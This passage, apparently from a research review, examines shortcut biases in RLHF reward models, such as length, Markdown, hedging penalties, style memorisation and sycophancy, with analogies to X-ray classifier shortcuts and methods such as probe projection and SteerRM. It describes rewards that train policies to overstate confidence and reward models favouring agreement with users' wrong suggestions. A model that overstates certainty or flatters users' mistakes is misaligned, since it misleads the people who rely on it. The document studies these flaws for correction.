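The doubled reward breaks the middle step of Fein and colleagues' ordering, because at zero confidence a correct answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. But a reward can follow the ordering and still encourage overconfidence. If an answer stated with confidence *q* earns *q* when correct and −*q* when wrong, and has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is (2*p* − 1)*q*, so a model that is 51% sure does best by claiming to be certain. A reward model could therefore pass every test in the hedging experiment and still train a policy to overstate its confidence, because the sizes of the differences between rewards matter as well as the order of the rewards.

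Whether a model should answer also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at 99%.

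Training can also fail to find the honest policy even when the reward favours it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models whose stated confidence starts in a narrow range rarely state values outside it, so reinforcement learning has few other values to reinforce.

All of these rewards depend on checking whether the answer is right, but developers use reward models mostly for tasks where no program can do this. Leng and colleagues' remedies use the reward model's own scores instead. One gives a bonus for high confidence when an answer scores above the recent average, and a penalty for high confidence when it scores below. For Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, calibration error was 0.05 with this method and 0.17 with ordinary RLHF. But if the reward model scores a wrong answer above the recent average, the method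 rewards the policy for being confident in it.

### Might users simply prefer direct answers?

A developer could object, with some justification, that people dislike constant disclaimers, so a reward model that penalises hedging is working as intended. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a user study in which hedging only the AI's mistakes cut people's acceptance of those mistakes from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on their acceptance of correct responses. When the AI chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on mistakes. Acceptance of the correct responses it hedged dropped from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the mistakes it hedged fell only from 57% to 41%. These changes were not statistically significant, but they suggest that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good.

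In Zhou and colleagues' user study, people treated plain statements as confident ones. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with "I'm sure". When an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. In a trivia game where the AI hedged its wrong answers and used confident phrases for its right ones, players correctly decided whether to rely on it 97% of the time.

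Other players had an AI that was sometimes confidently wrong in the first 20 rounds. They made the correct decision in 76% of those rounds, but only 86% of the later rounds, when its wording was reliable. Players whose AI had at first hedged some correct answers did worse early on (66%) but reached 98% later. Each version had only 25 players, but the difference suggests that people find it harder to recover from an AI's misplaced confidence than from its misplaced doubt.

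Three of the five reward models, more often than not, ranked a confident wrong answer, such as "The answer is Sydney", above a hedged correct one, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". A preference for directness can't justify that ranking, though it is a good reason to rank a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, as Fein and colleagues' ordering already does.

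## Can a better test set expose a reward model's shortcuts?

The studies of length, lists and hedging each built a test for one suspected feature. Developers choosing a reward model more often look at its score on a general benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers marked as better or worse. Radiology offers three ways to check whether a shortcut has inflated that score: compare it with the score of a baseline that ignores content, test the model on data from a new source, and score important subgroups separately.

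### Baselines that ignore the content

Picking answers by their form alone is the preference-data equivalent of ranking patients by hospital alone. On the open-ended questions that Singhal and colleagues used, always picking the longer answer would have matched the label 55.7% of the time. Their reward model matched it 61.5% of the time, so length alone could account for about half of its advantage over guessing.

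Length is the obvious rule to try, but a dataset may contain others nobody has thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points", each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program then runs every pattern on the whole dataset and keeps those that are associated with the label both in one part of the data and in a part held back for checking.

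They ran this search on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and uses its own scoring rule. The last column below gives the scores of the reward model that led the benchmark, the Llama-based model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

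| Subset | Prompts | Patterns that survived | Example (odds ratio) | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 163 | Over 300 words: wrong (6.4) | 98.4 |
| Safety | 450 | 61 | Refusal phrase, prompt about personal information: correct (161) | 96.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | 3 | Section headings: correct (2.8) | 84.6 |
| Ties | 102 | 195 | Much longer than the prompt: wrong (2.0) | 81.2 |
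| Math | 183 | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step": correct (22.7) | 77.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 0 | None | 66.3 |

An odds ratio compares how common a pattern is in two groups. The published figures for Focus imply that about 90% of the wrong answers have more than 300 words, which is odds of 9 to 1. About 60% of the correct answers are that long, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing 9 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 6, close to the published 6.4.

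Those shares are enough to estimate what a rule based on length would score. Suppose the rule picks at random among the answers of 300 words or fewer, or among all four if every answer is longer. If the lengths of the four answers were independent, it would be right with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.86 + 0.6 \times 0.73 \times 0.25 \approx 0.45.$$

The first term covers prompts where the correct answer is short, and the 0.86 accounts for wrong answers that are also short. The second term covers prompts where all four answers are long and the rule picks at random. So a single cutoff on word count scores about 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. Lists and bold type also mark the wrong answers in Focus, so a rule that also used them might do better.

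The cue probably comes from how Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers. Focus is meant to test whether a reward model can recognise an answer that stays on topic. To get off-topic answers, the team had a language model alter each prompt slightly and then collected answers to the altered version. They checked this method by hand but did not filter the individual answers. Correct and wrong answers therefore came from different procedures, much as most of the sick patients in the pneumonia study came from one hospital and most of the healthy patients from another.

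A benchmark like this can reward shortcuts. Long answers in Focus are usually wrong, so a reward model can score well just by penalising length. The leading model does penalise length, at least on the mathematics problems that Fein and colleagues used, and it scores 98.4 on Focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, beat it on Math by 12 points but scored only 80.5 on Focus. The length penalty may be inflating the leading model's Focus score, though off-topic answers may just be easy for a trained reward model to spot. Scoring the model only on prompts where the correct answer is not among the shortest would help to separate the two explanations.

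In Safety, the correct answer is always the one that does not comply with the request. Roughly 45% of the correct answers contain a word such as "cannot" or "unable", compared with 7% of the wrong ones. The odds ratio of 161 is for a narrower pattern, a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information. Apologetic words in general have a ratio of 25.5. Both ratios are approximate. No wrong answer in the checking data matched the first pattern, so its ratio would be infinite without some adjustment, and apologetic words appear in at most about 3% of the answers.

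A reward model should favour refusals on harmful prompts, but if a test set contains only such prompts, a model that ranks every refusal above every helpful answer will get full marks. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by including 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, alongside 284 harmful ones. A refusal counts as wrong on the harmless prompts.

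None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in the instruction-following subset. Each prompt there includes a rule that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u", and both the correct and the wrong examples are ordinary model answers. The subset's small size makes patterns harder to confirm, but Ties is even smaller and has 195 surviving patterns. The leading model also does worst on the instruction-following subset. This could be because surface cues help it on the other subsets, or because checking for a missing letter is hard for a model that processes text as word fragments.

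These results describe only the dataset, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on it. They did test two classifiers trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, removing patterns from the text and measuring how the output changed. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no clear effect on either classifier, and three other patterns affected only one of them. Showing that a particular model uses a shortcut therefore takes a counterfactual pair, because a content-blind baseline shows only how well the shortcut could score on a benchmark.

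### What counts as another hospital?

Testing a radiology model at a new hospital changes the patients, the machines and the people writing the labels all at once. In preference data, the rough equivalents are the prompts, the language models that write the answers, and the annotators. A reward model's test set can differ from its training data in only one of these.

RewardBench 2 mainly replaces the old prompts with new ones. About 70% are unreleased questions people had asked a chatbot, and Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop may come from harder tasks and from choosing among four answers instead of two, so it doesn't measure how much the old scores depended on familiar material. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) gives a separate reason to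 distrust the old scores. It reports that, among top models, a higher score on the original benchmark went with worse results after RLHF.

A benchmark also stops being an external test once people develop methods on it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 subsets to refine an LLM judge's instructions, then tests the judge on the remaining 1,263. The two groups share no cases, but they come from the same sources. A judge whose instructions had drifted towards "prefer the refusal" or "prefer the shorter answer" would still do well on the remaining cases.

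The answer-writing models and the annotators have received less attention. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied both with two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked to chatbots. Each person's first message received up to four answers from a pool of 21 models, and the model they liked best wrote all the later answers. In the English part of the Community Alignment dataset, about 770 people in India and the United States chose between four answers written by a single model.

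For each dataset, the team trained 25 reward models, each time leaving out a different selection of users. Any given preference pair was in the training data of 20 of these models and missing from that of the other five. The memorisation score for a pair is

$$\text{memorisation} = \bar{p}_{\text{trained on the pair}} - \bar{p}_{\text{not trained on it}},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability that the models give to the answer the user preferred. If the 20 models give it 0.9 and the other five give it 0.6, the score is 0.3.

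The team then trained a small network to predict these quantities from facts about each pair, and measured how much each kind of fact affected its predictions. Larger numbers in the table mean more influence. "Held out" means the probability from the five models not trained on the pair.

| Kind of fact | PRISM, held out | PRISM, memorisation | Community, held out | Community, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
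| Which model wrote each answer | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – |
| How strongly users preferred the answer | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Facts about the user | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote the answer mattered most. The reward models never received this information directly, so they must have picked it up from the way each model writes. Recognising the author helps on average, as recognising the hospital did, because users agreed fairly well about which of the 21 models they liked, and the reward models ranked them in a very similar order (a rank correlation of over 0.8). It fails when a popular model writes the worse answer. The reward models did much worse on such pairs if they had not seen them in training, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions in the training data.

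When one model wrote both answers in a pair, the author's identity can't help rank them, just as the hospital can't help distinguish two of its own patients. The reward models did worse on these pairs too, though two answers from one model are also more alike and so harder to tell apart. A useful baseline would be to always pick the answer from the generally more popular model and compare that rule's accuracy with the reward models' 63% on held-out pairs.

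Verhoeven and colleagues' other main finding is that, on the Community data, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The team found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they raised. However, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to bring in more people with less education, and the team concluded that the reward models were memorising a trait of that wave. Another explanation is that people with less education may simply prefer different answers, in which case the reward models failed to generalise to a group of real users. The data can't really separate the two explanations, because the second wave contained almost nobody else. Either way, new annotators from the same recruitment drive are like new patients at the same hospital, and a test that used only them would have missed the problem.

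The memorisation results have several limits. The reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, though a smaller experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The team trained them for three passes through the data to make memorisation visible, although one pass gave the best accuracy, so a normally trained model should memorise less. The author's identity was the most influential kind of fact in PRISM, but on its own it explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation and 12% of the variation in held-out performance.

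Fein and colleagues found traces of the same sensitivity in finished reward models. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to each answer, relative to the median of the others. An answer with an unusually high probability under one model is, roughly, written in that model's style. They then correlated this measure with the reward. The average absolute correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12 for the five reward models, but each had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of particular language models. The newest reward models were no better than the one from 2023. These results link reward to style but don't show that style causes the reward, since a style may go with better answers. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, which exaggerated the influence of length in the same team's own data.

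Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole answer-writing models when testing. With PRISM, that could mean training on answers from 20 models and testing on pairs that include the 21st. For a reward model used in RLHF, the most important unfamiliar model to test on is the policy. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 reward models. Results were much worse when the reward model had been built from a different line of models than the policy, or trained on a different kind of prompt, even if it scored well on RewardBench 2. Among well-matched reward models, benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 led to similar results. The benchmark predicted performance in best-of-N selection much better, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

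### Crossing content with style

RM-Bench splits answers by style, as radiologists split patients by whether they had a chest drain, except that it creates its subgroups instead of looking for them. For each prompt, it has a correct answer and a wrong one, both written by GPT-4o except on harmful prompts, where an uncensored model supplied the wrong answers. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine combinations, which Liu and colleagues group into three settings:

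- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In one of their examples, a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat received a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its reward to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

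The table shows the accuracies of four of the nearly 40 reward models that the team tested in 2024. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B (first version) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM, Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

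The Skywork model had the best average, yet did slightly worse than guessing in the hard setting, where the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. On mathematics in that setting, it was right only 28.4% of the time. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM favours elaborate answers and SOLAR favours plain ones. SOLAR's hard score, the highest of the four, is therefore partly due to its bias. A model that ignored style would score about the same in all three settings, so the gap between the easy and hard scores is more informative than the hard score alone.

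The first Skywork model, which favoured elaborate answers in RM-Bench, scored 96.2 on Focus, where long answers with lists are usually wrong, so it can hardly have earned that score by preferring short, plain answers. Off-topic answers are probably easy to recognise, at least for this model. But this also means that Focus did not reveal the model's strong style bias, even though the test's long answers were well suited to revealing it.

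RM-Bench has surface cues of its own. GPT-4o introduced errors into the chat answers by rewriting them, which made them longer. In detailed plain text, the wrong versions average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351. A bias towards length therefore lowers a model's chat score even in the normal setting, where the two answers are supposed to match in style. In mathematics, the lengths are almost identical. The concise versions are summaries that average only 40 tokens in chat, so the hard setting often compares a correct answer of a sentence or two with a full page containing an error. A reader who hadn't noticed the error might well choose the longer answer.

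More recent results suggest that formatting accounts for part of the problem in the hard setting. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, including the first Skywork model. Suppressing ten internal features that respond to Markdown, without retraining, raised accuracy in the hard setting by an average of 7.3 points, while overall performance held steady.

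On RewardBench 2, the second-generation Skywork model scored 84.1 overall in 2025, and it still led when Fein and colleagues tested it for their 2026 paper. In those tests, the top five models scored within about five points of each other. The overall score is the average of six subset scores, so a surface cue that raised a model's Focus score by 12 points would raise its overall score by two, enough to change the ranking near the top. Reporting each subset score beside the score of a rule that ignores content would show developers how much of a lead might come from such cues.

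RM-Bench uses nine comparisons per prompt to cover length and Markdown. Testing every combination of the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, with each feature either present or absent, would take 32 versions of every answer and 1,024 comparisons per prompt. Test designers therefore have to choose which features to vary, just as they have to choose which annotators and answer-writing models to hold out. RM-Bench doesn't vary hedging, so a reward model could do equally well on all nine comparisons and still rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

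## Can shortcuts be seen by looking inside the model?

Most of the tests so far compare a model's scores on different inputs. Researchers can also examine the calculation that produces a score. With X-ray classifiers, they usually make a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the output. With reward models, they more often study the activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer.

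### How a saliency map is made

Grad-CAM, a common method for X-rays, uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 squares. This layer holds a set of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each square. As Irvin and colleagues explain, Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if that map's values rose. It then adds the weighted maps and enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray.

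In many classifiers, the final step averages each feature map over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Write $A_k(i)$ for the value of feature map *k* in square *i*, $w_k$ for the map's weight and *n* for the number of squares. The score is then

$$s = b + \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_k(i)\Big) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \underbrace{\sum_k w_k A_k(i)}_{\text{heat in square } i}.$$

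The score is the average of the heatmap plus a constant *b*. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that for such networks the heatmap is not independent evidence about a decision, because it is the same score spread over the image.

The formula also explains which cues a map can reveal. Suppose the grid has 49 squares. A metal token that adds 4.9 to one square raises the score by 0.1 and produces a bright spot. A trace of the hospital's image processing that adds 0.1 to all 49 squares raises the score by the same amount, but the map looks the same because every square brightens equally. In the pneumonia study, the hospital cues included the token, which showed up on heatmaps, and traces that were spread over most of the image.

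A chest drain has a location too, but it lies in the chest, often close to the collapsed lung, so a bright patch there looks like a correct diagnosis.

### Cues the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on shortcuts they had planted. In hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, for example, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

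To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes and measured how often the model switched to the cue's class. A model counted as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time. A normal model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then tried four kinds of saliency map. They also tried a method that ranks training images by their influence on the output, and TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a user-defined concept. On images that contained the cue, the saliency maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but did worse with the blur. The saliency maps also gave false alarms, marking the cue even when the model ignored it.

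A user who doesn't suspect the tag will mostly look at images without one. On those images, the explanations for models with and without the shortcut were too similar to show conclusively that one had it, as expected, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The test was also easier than a real audit, because an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. None of the explanations helped people who had not heard about possible cues. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only with visible cues. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, since they know what a metal token is and that it has nothing to do with pneumonia. In contrast to these results, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a measure that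 applies to every type of explanation to argue that some methods may reveal unknown cues.

### Maps against radiologists' markings

Radiologists have marked where the disease is on some of the Stanford X-rays, so researchers can check whether a heat map points to it. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) reports that two radiologists outlined each finding for the benchmark, and three others marked the same images to measure how well people do at the task. A map scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the outline.

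Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers on the NIH images, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches). On 520 findings, the convolutional network's maps hit 57.5% of the time, the transformer's 38.1%, and radiologists 88.8%. The results varied greatly by finding. The convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of the time for enlarged hearts in images from NIH, but 5.3% of the time for thickening of the lung's lining in images from Vietnam.

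A miss doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut, because the map itself may be inaccurate. The team therefore tested whether the maps could at least be used to spot wrong diagnoses. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were wrong, depending on the model and the hospital. For each reported finding, the team divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. If the chest holds 80% of the heat and fills half the image, the ratio is 1.6. If the heat is spread evenly, the ratio is 1.

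For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both right and wrong diagnoses. The table gives the AUC for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, first using the ratio and then using the classifier's own confidence (how far its score was from the threshold for reporting a finding).

| Test images | Heat on the chest | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
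| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Vietnam | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the ratio to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011 for either classifier, and it lowered the AUC by 0.023 for the convolutional network in Vietnam. The team had fitted the detector at NIH, where diagnoses with more heat on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence. In Vietnam such diagnoses were more likely to be right, so the detector adjusted for the ratio in the wrong direction.

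The ratio could in principle expose a classifier that relies on the corners of the film, but it would miss one that relies on chest drains, because a drain counts as part of the chest.

### Comparing maps from three models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replaced inspection by eye with a statistical comparison called OSCAR. In their X-ray experiment, the suspected cue was the patient's sex and the disease was fluid around the lungs. They built a training set in which almost everyone with fluid was a woman and almost everyone without it was a man, with only 25 exceptions on each side among 10,000 images. The method then has three steps:

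1. Train a test model on these skewed data, a baseline model on data balanced by sex, and a third model to predict sex.
2. Divide each model's saliency maps into regions, rank the regions by average heat in every test image, and take each region's median rank.
3. Remove from the test model's ranking, and from the sex model's, whatever the baseline's ranking predicts. Correlate what remains.

A high correlation means that where the test model differs from the baseline, it tends to use the same regions as the model that predicts sex. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the team evened out the training data. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, where gender predicted hair colour, the correlation started as high as 0.97.

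The method can detect a cue that people cannot see. But someone must already suspect the cue, have labels for it and train two extra models. The images must also line up well enough for a region to show the same thing in each.

Knowing the regions helped correct the model much more when the cues were concentrated. On the faces, the gender cues were mostly in areas such as the lower face. Turning down those regions raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 20.8% to 74.8% with one network design and from 17.2% to 38.0% with the other. On the X-rays, the cues were spread widely and overlapped with the places where fluid collects. The same correction raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 25.9% to 30.3% with one design and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% with the other.

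### Encoding a feature and using it

Achara and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the patient's sex from the activations. The probe's AUC was 0.924 for the model trained on skewed data and 0.909 for the balanced baseline. The AUCs were close even though the two models differed greatly in how they treated the sexes. A probe can show that a model encodes a feature, but not that the model's output depends on it.

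To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to edit the input or remove the feature from the activations, then see whether the output changes. If it does, that is good evidence of use. Achara and colleagues deleted the direction that the probe had found, and the predictions of both models barely changed. But the skewed model's poor results for the minority groups are strong evidence that it used sex. The information probably reached the output by other routes, which deleting one direction left open. An intervention that doesn't change the output may therefore have missed its target.

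The first kind of intervention is easy with text. Deleting the asterisks around bold type gives a counterfactual pair, and comparing the reward model's scores for the two versions measures the effect of the bold type directly, with less effort than making a heatmap. The same test on an X-ray requires an image generator such as RoentMod.

Heatmaps would also have little to highlight in most answers, because length, tone and vagueness are properties of the whole answer, unlike a hedge, which takes up only a few words. Some of these features, especially length, are hard to edit without changing something else. They are the best reason to look inside a reward model, where researchers can try to remove the feature from the activations without editing the text.

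### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues did this with a linear probe built in three steps:

1. Collect answers with the feature and answers without it, and record the activation **h** at the last token of each, just before the layer that turns it into a score.
2. Average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives the direction **p**.
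3. When scoring a new answer, measure how far its activation extends along **p**, and subtract that part.

In symbols,

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{without}} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p},$$

where α sets the strength and is normally 1.

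In the common design where the score is a linear function of the activation, $r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}).$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the answer's activation encodes the feature, and the second measures how much the score depends on that direction. Suppose **p** is a hedging direction and **w·p** is −2. Removing the direction raises the score of a hedged answer with **p·h** = 1.5 by 3 points and the score of a direct answer with **p·h** = 0.25 by half a point, so the penalty for hedging shrinks by 2.5 points. If **w·p** were zero, removing the direction would not change the score, even if the probe identified hedges perfectly.

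With α = 1, this calculation also forces the two groups used to build the probe to have the same average score. Success on those examples is therefore guaranteed, so evidence that the method works has to come from other questions.

The table shows results, in percentage points, on questions kept for testing. The length columns give accuracy when the correct mathematics solution was concise minus accuracy when it was verbose, so a negative number means the model did better when it was verbose. The hedging columns give the fall in accuracy when only the correct answer was hedged.

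| Reward model | Length gap, before | Length gap, after | Hedging fall, before | Hedging fall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | −34.2 | −0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 11.8 | 3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13.9 | 3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 25.0 | 6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

The gap can close without the model improving. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it had never been able to judge the solutions and now lacked the length bonus. The Allen Institute's model improved from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the Llama-based Skywork model's improvement was too small to be statistically clear.

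The removal worked best on the penalty for hedging. On general-knowledge questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer. After the removal, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked that answer first and 33.7% of the time when it hadn't. The activations evidently contained some information about which questions the model could judge, but the penalty had outweighed it, much as the drain outweighed signs of disease in Kina and Petersen's network. The removal did not work for the larger Qwen-based model on school mathematics, where it still preferred the direct version 60.8% of the time when it had ranked a wrong answer first.

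The test and the probe used the same hedge, word for word, so Fein and colleagues also looked at RewardBench 2, where they found 257 cases in which removing the direction changed the preferred answer. An LLM judge rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty, 3.29 on a ten-point scale compared with 2.40, a real but modest difference. The length direction may partly represent rewritten text, because the verbose solutions had gone through an extra rewrite.

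Full removal sometimes discards useful information. It raised the correlation between the preferred confidence rating and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based Skywork model. Partial removal (α = 0.5) left the Skywork model's correlation at 0.35.

Answer position was the third bias that the team classed as removable. All five models judged multiple-choice answers more accurately when the correct option was in certain positions. Removal clearly reduced this variation in three models, most of all in DeBERTa. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it stayed at about 7.6.

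Removing all three biases lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than 2.3 points in any version. The practical benefit was also small, at least for length. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa.

### Biases that did not come out

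The method worked less well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a line to each question in which the user suggested an answer. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion, it still favored a wrong one between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in some cases, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On a set of reasoning tasks, the larger Qwen-based model's harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while its helpful agreement, where a correct suggestion fixed a mistake, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school mathematics, the Allen Institute's model's helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and its harmful agreement rose.

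The probe had detected agreement, whether or not the agreement was correct. Separating correct from mistaken agreement would require a direction in the activations specific to agreeing with a mistake, and there is little sign of one. A linear classifier trained to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77.

The team also classed sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles as too complex for one direction. That may well be true, but the evidence here is thinner and doesn't establish it. The team measured only how well a linear classifier could detect style, and did not report how removing a style direction changed the rewards. The classifier's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.85, and after they removed one direction it dropped to about 0.54 in four of the five models. Answer position in DeBERTa gave similar figures (0.65, then 0.52), and the team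 counted that as a simple bias.

### Splitting activations into features

A direction made from two averages can mix the target feature with whatever else differs between the groups. A sparse autoencoder can separate features more finely. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In SteerRM, Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that turn 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, with only about 34 to 50 active at a time in the layers they used. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the asterisks that mark bold type.

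To find the features for formatting, the team had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, each paired with a copy that had the same words but no markup. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version and kept the top ten. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero, rebuilds the activation and lets the calculation continue. Most of the leading candidates were in the first few layers, where a network handles surface patterns.

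Scores rose by an average of 7.3 points in RM-Bench's hard setting but fell by an average of 5.1 points in the easy setting. Some loss is a good sign, since bias raises a model's score in the easy setting. For the first Skywork model, the gap between the two settings shrank from 41.6 points to 27.4. The remaining gap may be due largely to length.

Sun and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is necessary because a simpler method reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. That method subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every answer. Plain answers have no formatting to remove, so subtracting the full average makes their activations unlike those the model normally processes. Fein and colleagues' projection subtracts from each answer only what that answer contains, so the simpler method's failure is weak evidence about how well projection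 would work. Neither study compared projection with an autoencoder on the same task.

SteerRM has clearer limits elsewhere:

- **Depth.** The autoencoders came from the original language model, not the reward models built on it, and they rebuilt activations well only in the first ten layers. A bias that takes shape later is out of reach.
- **Transfer.** Features chosen on the Skywork model suited some other models badly. In the reward model from the Tulu 3 project, they raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%, and the overall average fell by 6.5 points.
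- **Mixed features.** One feature that responded to headings and code blocks also responded to software installation instructions, so suppressing it may remove some content.

The method worked on one bias besides formatting. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. Each change amounts to about ten of the 200 test pairs.

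### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Probes and SteerRM both start from a feature that someone already suspects, but Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did not need one in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. This method requires no access to activations, but it shows in full how a model scores one small set of answers.

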